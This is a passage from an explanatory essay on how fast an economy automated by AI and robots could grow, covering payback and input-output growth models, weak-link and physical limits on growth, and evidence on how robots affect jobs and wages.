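The second method asks how long a robot would take to earn back its own cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again by matching the most productive workers:

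$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

Binder calculates a much shorter payback from almost the same earnings. He assumes a robot replaces labour at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, which is worth about $263,000, but he expects mass production to bring its price down to $30,000. The robot then pays for itself in about six weeks. Both calculations assume that the robot works as fast as a person and hardly ever stops. If it cost $100,000 and worked at half a person's speed, it would pay for itself in nine months at $30 an hour, still quickly enough to attract plenty of investors.

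Doubling the robot population would also require doubling the number of factories, which the payback time only partly accounts for. A robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the factory's owner can spread the cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population doubled every year, the owner would need to recover that cost in one year, so the charge per robot would be about ten times higher. Building factories in weeks would cost even more. Davidson and Hadshar say these effects lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then cut it back to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay may be half of a robot's cost.

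The two estimates agree less strongly than they seem to. Each includes large corrections in opposite directions, and both rely on AI doing much of the managing. The authors put less weight on the second method and say that the first doublings would probably take a few years. These methods can't give an estimate much more precise than "one to three years".

### How experience would speed things up

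If each robot always took the same amount of work and materials to build, the number of robots would keep growing at the same percentage rate. But manufacturers usually get better with practice. If robots took half as much work and material to build, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

Studies of other industries give an idea of how much practice that takes. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. It takes one to ten doublings in chemicals and two to ten in energy. Computer chips are a famous exception, needing only a fifth of a doubling. Forethought expects the number of robots would have to double one to five times.

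Suppose it takes three doublings, and that the first ones take a year each. The first three take three years in total, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after those take nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. The total time gets closer and closer to six years but never reaches it:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

In this calculation, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years, so some limit, such as the supply of energy, would have to slow growth before then. If it takes five doublings to halve the cost, the same calculation gives ten years.

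The evidence from humanoids so far is less encouraging. Todd's assumption about falling prices implies that the price of a robot halves after about three doublings, but the latest yearly fall in the average price implies about eight. That is only one year of data, so it shouldn't count for much. A more serious problem is that the growth rate doubles only if factories, furnaces and power stations become cheaper too. According to the note, a single type of capital that doesn't get cheaper could hold back growth.

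### Binder's calculation from official tables

Binder avoids some of these problems by counting everything production requires. He uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau surveys what businesses buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables of what each industry buys from every other. The newest detailed set covers 2017 and about 400 industries. The row for electricity, for instance, shows how much electricity aluminium smelters use per dollar of aluminium they produce.

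If nobody consumes anything, every dollar of output has three possible uses, which leads to this equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x is the output of each industry in a year.
- A is what production uses up, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium.
- D is what it takes to replace capital that wears out.
- B is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output.
- g is the growth rate, so gBx is the new capital that growth requires.

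An economy with only one good makes this easier to follow. Call the good "kit", and suppose that producing $1 of kit a year uses up 40 cents of kit, wears out another 10 cents and requires $1 of kit already installed. These numbers are invented. Then

1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + g × 1

so g is 0.5 a year, and output doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years. If people also consumed 40 cents of every dollar, only 10 cents would be left for growth and doubling would take about seven years. If the factories ran twice as many hours, each dollar of output would need only 50 cents of installed kit. Wear per dollar would halve too, provided that kit wears out with age and not with use. The growth rate would then be 0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1 a year, and output would double in under eight months.

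In the full calculation, x is a list of hundreds of outputs, and A, D and B are tables with a row and a column for every industry. The mix of outputs now matters, because an economy that made too many shoes and too little steel would have leftover shoes it couldn't invest. The fastest steady growth comes from the mix in which every industry expands at the same rate with nothing left over. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix, and the largest possible g is called the Von Neumann growth rate.

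The model adds robots and computing as two industries. Instead of paying wages, every industry buys computing to replace all its workers, and also robots to replace those who did physical work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* prices a robot at $30,000 and a server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, at $425,000. If matching a human brain takes a quadrillion calculations a second, one such server running around the clock could replace about 130 workers. At $30 an hour, their work would cost about $7.8 million a year, so the server would pay for itself in about three weeks.

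The results depend on how intensively plants use their machines. In the table, "wartime" means every plant is staffed around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Use of machines | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.72 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
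| Wartime | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of every week | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

These are continuous growth rates, so at 0.56, output rises by about 75 per cent in a year (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75), and at 0.79 it more than doubles. Output doubles in about 15 months at the lower rate (0.693 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.24 years) and about ten and a half months at the higher one (0.693 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.88 years). Tables for other advanced economies give similar results.

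Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but his table shows the growth rate falling by about two-fifths. More importantly, the economy would still double every year or two. The cost of computing should be tested over a wider range, though, because estimates of how much computing it takes to match a brain span a factor of ten thousand. If the quadrillion figure is in the middle of that range, the true cost could be a hundred times higher.

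A robot that pays for itself in six weeks doesn't lead to an economy that doubles in six weeks, because robots account for only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix, and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Most of the output is the heavy equipment and buildings that production needs. Construction rises from 4.7 per cent of output today to 19.5 per cent, and machinery from 1.1 per cent to 17.1 per cent.

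That shift is also the best reason to be cautious about the method. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed fairly little between those years. The tables record how industries bought and sold in one year, and nobody has tested them on an economy with sixteen times the share of machinery and no workers.

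Binder thinks his growth rates are more likely to be too low than too high, because factories in 2017 were designed around people. A factory without people needs no offices, canteens or payroll department. It could also use less expensive equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Older production methods might also help, because American industry has spent the past seventy years replacing workers with costly machinery and now needs more capital for each dollar of output. By his calculation, the growth rate that the economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. With such changes included, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than the one-year figure, because it combines several rough adjustments and mixes production methods from different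 decades.

These rates describe the fastest an automated economy could grow, and they don't predict that anyone will build one. A forum member who reposted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy is nowhere near the fastest-growing mix. It has plenty of shops, houses and hospitals but few machine tools. Binder starts with a simple model in which investors set up a separate automated sector inside the existing economy. The sector's capital, K, grows for two reasons. It reinvests everything it makes, which adds gK a year, and the old economy invests a share s of its output Y in it:

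dK/dt = gK + sY

Suppose the sector starts with nothing, and that Y stays roughly constant. Multiplying both sides by e^(−gt) and rearranging gives

d/dt [K e^(−gt)] = sY e^(−gt)

Adding this up from the start to time t gives

K e^(−gt) = (sY/g)(1 − e^(−gt))

and multiplying by e^(gt) gives the result:

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

At first, the growth comes almost entirely from outside investment. Later, the exponential term dominates, and the sector grows at rate g no matter how small the investment was.

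The economy has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old one. If that takes $3 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, about the present American ratio, then K must reach 3Y, which happens after

t = ln(1 + 3g/s) ÷ g

About 13 per cent of American output now goes into buildings and equipment, including housing. If all of that investment went to the automated sector and g was 0.56, the economy would double in 4.7 years. If only a thousandth of output went there, 130 times less, doubling would take about 13 years, which is less than three times as long. A few determined investors could therefore start the process without most of the economy taking part, as long as someone would sell them the machines.

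Binder's fuller model drops the simple model's assumption that a dollar now spent on a new house could buy a lathe instead. It divides the economy into 71 sectors, each limited by the equipment it already has, and calculates the fastest route to the ideal mix while people keep consuming as much as they do now. He uses energy output as the main measure because everything needs energy and it is slow to expand.

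| Energy output compared with today | Machines used as they are now | Machines running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling is the slowest because the economy has to build the industries that build everything else. Machinery and metals double within months, since they are a small part of today's economy. Power stations take longer because the economy already has many of them and each needs a lot of capital. Tearing down existing buildings for their parts would save a few months at most, because most buildings are homes or otherwise in use, and parts from houses are little help in making machinery.

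Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive early in the boom, because investors would bid up the price of machinery and the wages of construction workers. Underused factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before.

If machines run nonstop, there are more than 20 million robots in the model after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Denain and Rivière, who studied parts and factory space, thought production could reach millions of humanoids a year within three years of a sudden rise in demand. The two results are broadly compatible, which is reassuring because the methods differ so much.

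But the model can't show a shortage of a single part, because it treats a robot as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment and doesn't count the precision gears in its joints separately. If the 20 million robots were humanoids with six of the joint gears called planetary reducers each, they would need 120 million reducers, or forty years of present world output. Gear makers can expand, but the model assumes they do so as easily as the rest of the machinery industry.

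These forecasts also start from the point when AI and robots can already do every job in production and working designs exist. The 4.3 years exclude the time needed to reach that point and to build each new factory.

### Physical output is not GDP

Doubling physical output would not necessarily double GDP, because GDP adds up goods and services at their prices. When goods become cheap, producing more of them adds less to GDP.

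Statisticians usually calculate economic growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. An economy might double its output of factory goods in a year while its output of services that people provide stays the same. If people spend half their money on factory goods, measured GDP rises by about 41 per cent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). If those goods have become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, GDP rises by about 7 per cent (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). Only the first increase passes Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 30 per cent, even though the output of goods doubles in both cases.

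New products add to the problem because they have no earlier price to compare with. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". Binder does not try to convert his results into GDP. He argues that employment, military strength and material comfort depend on how much an economy makes, whatever the goods sell for.

Binder and the economists who expect modest growth therefore disagree partly about what to measure. An economy's output of steel, drones and houses could double every year while its GDP grew at a pace that China has managed in the past. That would still transform the balance of power between countries. It would do less for people who need a nurse, if nursing were among the jobs that only people did.

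The measures also differ in how useful they would be as early signs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows six signs that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital and a growing amount of capital for each dollar of output. The lab cautions that these signs would be consistent with a coming explosion but would not prove it. Most of them would also appear in a data-centre boom that involved no robots. Rising orders for machine tools and precision gears would be a more direct sign, because those industries grow first in Binder's model.

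## What could keep growth slow even if robots were capable?

Even if robots could do most manual work, growth would stay slow if some essential job still needed people, or if producers lacked materials, customers or permission to expand. Economists mostly stress the jobs that would still need people. This is the strongest objection to an industrial explosion, but its strength depends on how many of those jobs are in industry and who could learn them. Material shortages would probably matter much less. Low saving gets less attention than either but could slow growth a great deal.

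### The last task in the workshop

Suppose a workshop of 100 people makes 100 gearboxes a day. Each gearbox requires 20 tasks, with five people assigned to each task. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do them in any quantity. If the same five people keep doing the remaining task, the workshop still makes only 100 gearboxes a day.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such a task a "weak link". They allow for some substitution, since an economy can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in the workshop. At one or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

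(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 0.9 per cent. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third of the economy, and unlimited output from a third of the economy would raise GDP by 19 per cent (the paper rounds this down to 18). With 95 per cent of the economy automated, output would rise about 3.6-fold.

Binder replies that workers who lose their old tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. In the workshop, the other 95 people would learn the last task, and output would reach 2,000 gearboxes a day. Jones and Tonetti's formula omits this effect because it keeps the amount of labour on the last tasks fixed. If everyone moved, their model would give a further factor of 20, or about 72 in all. Binder's twentyfold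 figure is more cautious because it assumes that no substitution is possible.

His reply assumes that every displaced worker can do the last task as well as its current workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* guesses that robots could not do a few per cent of industrial tasks, mainly work done by feel, out of sight, and routing cables and other floppy things. It expects AI to talk inexperienced people through such jobs, as Forethought does in its first stage. That seems plausible for plugging in cables, but less so for repairing a high-voltage transformer. If only a quarter of the 95 could learn the last task, the workshop's output would rise less than sixfold.

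Even the full twentyfold increase is only 4.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would run out of workers in a little over four years. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the last task, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year, plus any growth in the workforce. Binder expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. He may be right, but that is a separate prediction that the twentyfold calculation doesn't support.

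The effect on growth also depends on which tasks are left for people. Jones and Tonetti's examples include looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring resembles work that a growing industrial sector would need. The others would hold back GDP, which counts services, much more than the output of steel or robots. Installation, maintenance and repair are a bigger concern for industrial growth, because they make up about 6 per cent of the labour in the industries that would be automated in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If people had to do all of this work, output could grow about 17-fold before labour ran short.

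Some weak links involve no labour. *Weak point in most important century*, a post on Cold Takes, a blog that takes explosive growth seriously, considers a case where AIs could design and run experiments but couldn't get regulatory clearance for them. It acknowledges that the last 1 per cent could then hold back everything else. Retraining workers would not help, because the experiments would still need clearance.

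### Forecasts of small gains

How soon the weak links disappear depends on the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. This means that machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, it would take 77 years for the human share to fall from 19 per cent to 5. At 4 per cent a year, the rate they use for the computer industry, it would take 33 years.

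In simulations where AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that faster case, simulated incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their results have also changed between drafts. In their main scenario, income per person in 2060 was 19 per cent above its old trend in January's draft, but 13 per cent above it in March's. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then,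 because he thinks automation will come sooner. He also expects the weak links that remain after 2030 to be mostly things like energy, not human labour.

The best-known forecast of a small effect dates from 2024, when Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or about 1 per cent in total. He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by 15 per cent on tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP, the gain would be 0.75 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

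Binder criticizes the forecast for essentially assuming that AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years. That assumption has already failed, since AI now solves long-standing open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The forecast's total could still be roughly right if firms adopt AI slowly, but the forecast offers very little evidence about an economy in which AI can do every job.

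Economists in 2026 are less dismissive of the technology, though many still expect a slow start. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises an article in which Charles Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, says AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. An earlier version of that article, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to this idea.

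Erik Brynjolfsson, another economist, thinks the gains have begun to show. In February 2026 he noted that American statisticians had cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy grew at an annual rate of about 3.7 per cent at the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). More output from almost the same number of workers means higher productivity. But one year of data can't show that AI caused the increase, and hardly any of it could have come from general-purpose robots.

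### Building delays, ores and energy

*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests several physical limits on an economy that has automated everything. The simplest is that a factory produces nothing while it is under construction. In a fast-growing economy this is expensive, because the same materials could have been helping to make more machines. If new equipment waits τ years before it starts work, the economy needs e^(gτ) times as much capital for each dollar of output. In the one-good economy described earlier, which reinvested 50 cents of every dollar, the growth rate then has to satisfy

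g × e^(gτ) = 0.5

With a one-year wait, the annual growth rate g falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, and doubling takes two years instead of 1.4. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout construction, with the last going in just before the factory opens.

The table shows the results of the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* for plants staffed around the clock with normal maintenance stops.

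| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No delays or shortages | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Buildings wait 6 months, equipment about 5 weeks | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Buildings wait 2 years, equipment 6 months | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 20 times the capital | 0.75 | 0.9 years |
| Oil and gas need 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Oil and gas need 20 times the capital | 0.23 | 3.0 years |
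| All power from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| All power from solar with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Poorer ores would hardly slow growth, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Realistic increases in the cost of mining metals and other minerals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious constraint. Building the factories, machines and infrastructure for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An automated economy would therefore have to run mainly on electricity after its first two doublings.

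The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not get a grid through a winter night, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed this out. His combined estimate of 0.59, or a doubling every 1.2 years, is also optimistic. It includes delays and doubles the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, but the electrified economies in the table grow more slowly even without delays. If delays slowed them in the same proportion, they would double in about 1.7 to 1.8 years.

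Delays matter more at the start. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, realistic delays lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four, even with machines running nonstop. But these limits don't come close to bringing growth back to 2 per cent.

### The argument over chips

Advanced computer chips, which AI workers need in order to run, could limit growth, though we can't tell from Binder's tables whether they would. One reader of his first article had long assumed that chip output would be the hardest thing to double. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He doubted that chips would delay the transition, but said he hadn't studied the question in detail and might have missed a shortage hidden inside a larger industry.

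The reader wasn't persuaded, because chipmaking is extremely complex and nobody knows whether more money can make up for long waits when an industry has to multiply in size. Perhaps chips would become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another reader said that the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, for the newest chips, might be hard to multiply, but that factories for older designs would be much easier to copy.

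Whether growth stays slow depends mostly on how much computing each AI worker needs. At Binder's rate of 130 workers per eight-chip server, replacing 130 million workers would take eight million chips. If each worker needed a thousand times as much computing, it would take eight billion. Binder concedes that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects them to fall quickly. Using older chips doesn't remove the problem, because the same work takes more of them and more electricity.

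### Who would buy the output?

Factories normally expand because people want what they make. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that growth would still depend on consumer demand even if machine owners spent all their income on more machines. Production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the owners would be left with the equivalent of China's empty cities. Even the very rich can use only so much, since a collector with a hundred cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them.

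Binder answers that people are nowhere near that point. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than 3.3 doublings, not counting anything that cheap production would newly make affordable. But poor people's needs create demand only if they have money to spend, so his answer depends on who receives the income from the machines.

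Demand could also come from buyers other than consumers. Governments could order weapons without any obvious upper limit, and a company could keep building to stay ahead of a rival. The objection that demand would limit growth is therefore much weaker in an arms race than in a peaceful economy that supplies households.

### What if people consumed most of it?

Even with plenty of buyers, consumption slows growth because output that people consume can't be used to build factories. As a rough rule, the growth rate is proportional to the share of output that the economy reinvests after replacing what has worn out. The table applies this rule to Binder's combined estimate of 0.59.

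| Share reinvested | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 50 per cent | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 30 per cent | 0.18 | 3.9 years |
| 20 per cent | 0.12 | 5.9 years |

Binder puts the doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output at 20 months. This is shorter than in the table because Binder starts from a higher growth rate.

The first doubling of energy output depends less on saving, because at that stage the machinery industries can't expand any faster however much money investors offer. In Binder's transition model, without building delays, a saving rate of 50 per cent lengthens the first doubling only from 2.4 years to 2.6. A rate of 30 per cent lengthens it to 3.8 years, and a rate of 20 per cent to just under six.

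How much would people choose to save? Economists often use a formula for this:

growth = (r − ρ) ÷ η

Here r is the fastest possible growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that a disaster wipes out their investment, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at about 0.1 and η at about 1.5, people in an economy that could grow at 0.59 a year would choose about 0.32, which doubles the economy every 2.2 years. The formula assumes one planner decides for everybody, which poorly describes rival companies and states. Today's saving rate is also a weak guide to how much people would save, because an automated economy would offer much better returns.

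### How slowly machines spread

Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. The Foundation for American Innovation cites research that finds only one clear break in the trend of American productivity over 130 years. It came around 1930, about half a century after the first public power stations opened, when electricity had spread through industry. Binder points out that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but people could try a chatbot in a browser, whereas a robot has to be delivered, installed and kept running.

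Installation is often the largest expense. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that fitting an industrial arm into a production line costs several times as much as the arm itself. Waymo also has to map each new city and adapt its software. These costs could keep growth slow with today's AI, but AGI could remove most of them, because a robot with human-level intelligence could do much of the work itself.

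Better AI would do less to speed up certification. A regulator or insurer may want to see a machine work for thousands of hours before allowing it near the public. Better AI can't shorten that testing, although a larger fleet can accumulate the hours sooner. Machines on private sites face less of this scrutiny, which may be why driverless haul trucks are increasingly common in mines.

Maintenance could also keep growth slow. If every 20 hours of robot work needed an hour of human repair, the supply of repair workers would limit how much robots could do, however many were built. Robots that fix other robots would solve the problem, but repair is among the hardest jobs to automate because each breakdown is different.

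New factories, mines and power stations also need land, and neighbours may object. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it, because some state or country would eventually permit it in order to collect the profits that stricter ones gave up. This argument is more convincing for the world as a whole than for any one place. A permissive country would still need machine tools, chips and gears from countries that could refuse to sell them.

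Binder also argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when the arrival of AGI is uncertain by decades. That is fair for a forecast of this century, but a few years could matter a lot to a government that wants to know how much time it has to prepare.

### If machines really did everything

Neither Acemoglu's forecast nor Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument contradicts Binder's calculation, because both describe economies in which people still do essential work. When Jones and Tonetti let machines take over every task, growth explodes in their model too. Slow adoption and expensive integration delay this. If AI workers needed a thousand times the expected computing, they might cost more than people and so would not meet Binder's definition of AGI.

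Building delays, energy, demand and saving would still matter even if people did no work, and together they can slow growth more than any of them does alone. An economy that runs on solar power and has realistic building delays could grow at about 0.38 a year if it reinvested all its net output. It would double every 3.6 years if it reinvested half, and every nine years if it reinvested a fifth. Doubling every nine years means growing by about 8 per cent a year, which is slower than China grew for decades.

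*The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore goes too far when it treats every forecast of slow growth as a forecast about technology. A fully automated economy could grow at a familiar pace if its owners chose to consume most of its output. Binder doubts that they would, because rivals would overtake them. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

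## Who would lose work, and who would own the robots?

Robots could make a country much richer while workers receive a shrinking share of its income. Industrial robots have already eliminated jobs and lowered wages in parts of the United States, though in Germany new service jobs made up for the factory losses. According to economic theory, if machines could do all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, while wages might rise or fall. Who owns the robots will depend largely on whether a few companies control the AI models, data and chips that robots need.

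### How robots change a job before they remove it

Liu gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over carrying goods while people continue to pick, pack, check quality and deal with exceptions. The workers keep their job titles, but their work changes. If walking used to take up a third of a picker's shift, the same staff can now pick 50% more, or two-thirds of them can pick as much as before. The company can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. Employment statistics show whether people have jobs but not what they do at work, so the first signs of the change may be a faster pace, shorter hours or lower pay.

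Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that robots saved some warehouse workers miles of walking a day, but that Amazon sometimes raised those workers' targets. According to Carrier Management (2020), Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones.

The faster pace may have changed how workers get hurt. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* describes a study of more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, in which those with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones, especially in busy periods. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that workers alongside robots still called their days "not physically exhausting" in online posts.

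Newer robots also do some of the handling. QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026) describes a warehouse in North Carolina where robots that put items into storage are crowding out workers. Jacobin's *A Sober Look at Amazon’s Automation Drive* (2025) argues that Amazon is no closer to operating without workers, and predicts more surveillance and discipline instead. Both could be right, because a growing company can need fewer workers per parcel and still employ many.

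### Why wages can go either way

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, separate two opposing effects. Robots displace people from tasks, which lowers the demand for labour. They also make goods cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere, and this raises the demand for labour in tasks that people still do. The second effect depends on how much the robot saves:

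saving = 1 − (cost of the task with a robot ÷ cost with a worker)

If a worker costs $30 an hour, a robot that does the same work for $27 displaces the worker but frees only $3 an hour to spend on other things. A robot that costs $6 an hour also displaces the worker, but it frees $24. Robots that barely undercut people are therefore the worst kind for workers, and the first general-purpose robots to pay for themselves may well be like this.

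New kinds of work also raise wages. Warehouse robots need people to repair them, and few people a century ago could have imagined a web developer. But Trammell and Korinek point out that new work can't protect workers forever. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and once machines have all of them, they can do the new tasks too.

### What industrial robots did to jobs and pay

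To find out which effect was stronger, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of robots for each area, so they estimated its exposure from its industries. For each industry, they multiplied

share of local jobs in the industry × robots added per thousand workers in the industry

and then added up the results. If a tenth of a town's workers made cars, and carmakers added 50 robots per thousand workers, cars alone would give the town an exposure of five robots per thousand workers.

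American companies might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as bad labour relations. To reduce this problem, the two economists used how fast the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

They found that one more robot per thousand workers, about what the country added in those years, reduced the share of people with jobs in an area by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and other local businesses that lost customers. Nationally, the effects were smaller because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and the profits. The share of people with jobs fell by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42 per cent. The national figures are less certain because they rely on a model of trade between areas.

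The local result is fairly strong evidence that robots were the cause. The areas later most exposed to robots had shown no unusual trend in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990, and other machinery and computers had no similar effect.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach for Germany and found no fall in total employment. According to a summary by the Japanese research institute RIETI, robots replaced roughly 275,000 manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, about two per robot, but other sectors added as many. Most of the new jobs were in services for businesses.

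Few German factory workers lost their jobs to robots. Robots made workers more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role. Most of the adjustment came from factories hiring fewer young people, who started out in services instead. More young people also went to university, so they may not have been worse off in the long run. The clear losers were workers who had to leave their employer, since their earnings dropped and did not easily recover. Unions may explain part of the contrast with the United States, since Dauth and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated where unions were weaker.

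A company's own hiring record can also be misleading, because a company that buys robots may add jobs while its industry as a whole loses them. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites studies from France and Spain in which companies that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense.

### Which jobs general-purpose robots could reach

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34 per cent of all working hours. They can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, and they are cheaper than people for just 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, while nursing and general repair are not. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in the more exposed jobs, though this comparison alone can't show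 that robots caused the declines.

A robot often can't replace a worker because it does only part of the job. For example, robots can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as the welder (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*).

Anthropic calculates that if robot prices kept following past trends, robots would take 40 years to become cheaper than people for 10 per cent of tasks. 최 reports that this trend is a fall of about 3 per cent a year, or about 70 per cent over 40 years. The average price of a humanoid fell by about a fifth in the past year, and at that pace a 70 per cent fall would take between five and six years. The 40-year forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumption that prices keep following past trends. The faster fall doesn't show that the forecast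 is wrong by a factor of seven, because the price of a humanoid is only part of the cost of automating a job.

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) looked at what robots might do if research succeeds. They had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how closely each of 16 robot capabilities relates to each of 52 human abilities, then added up the ratings for each ability. Knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings scored 11.75 out of 16, and writing scored 0.31. They then scored each of 774 occupations by averaging the ability scores, weighted by how much the occupation needs each ability.

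Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and lorry drivers rank near the top of Sartor and colleagues' index of jobs that robots could affect, and university language teachers rank last. Exposed jobs tend to be worse paid and need less education, the reverse of the pattern for language models. Airline pilots rank fourteenth, though nobody expects robots to replace them soon, so the researchers describe the index as an upper limit on where robots could affect work. Repair work ranks high on this index but low on Anthropic's, so repairers are probably safe from today's robots but not from the ones that developers hope to build.

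The record of factory arms is a poor guide to the effects of general-purpose robots. Arms mostly displaced people in manufacturing, who could look for work in warehouses, shops, care or offices. General-purpose robots could enter several of those fields at once, while language models took over office work. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can already do tasks that make up about 80 per cent of working time. Many tasks in the business services that absorbed Germany's young workers suit language models.

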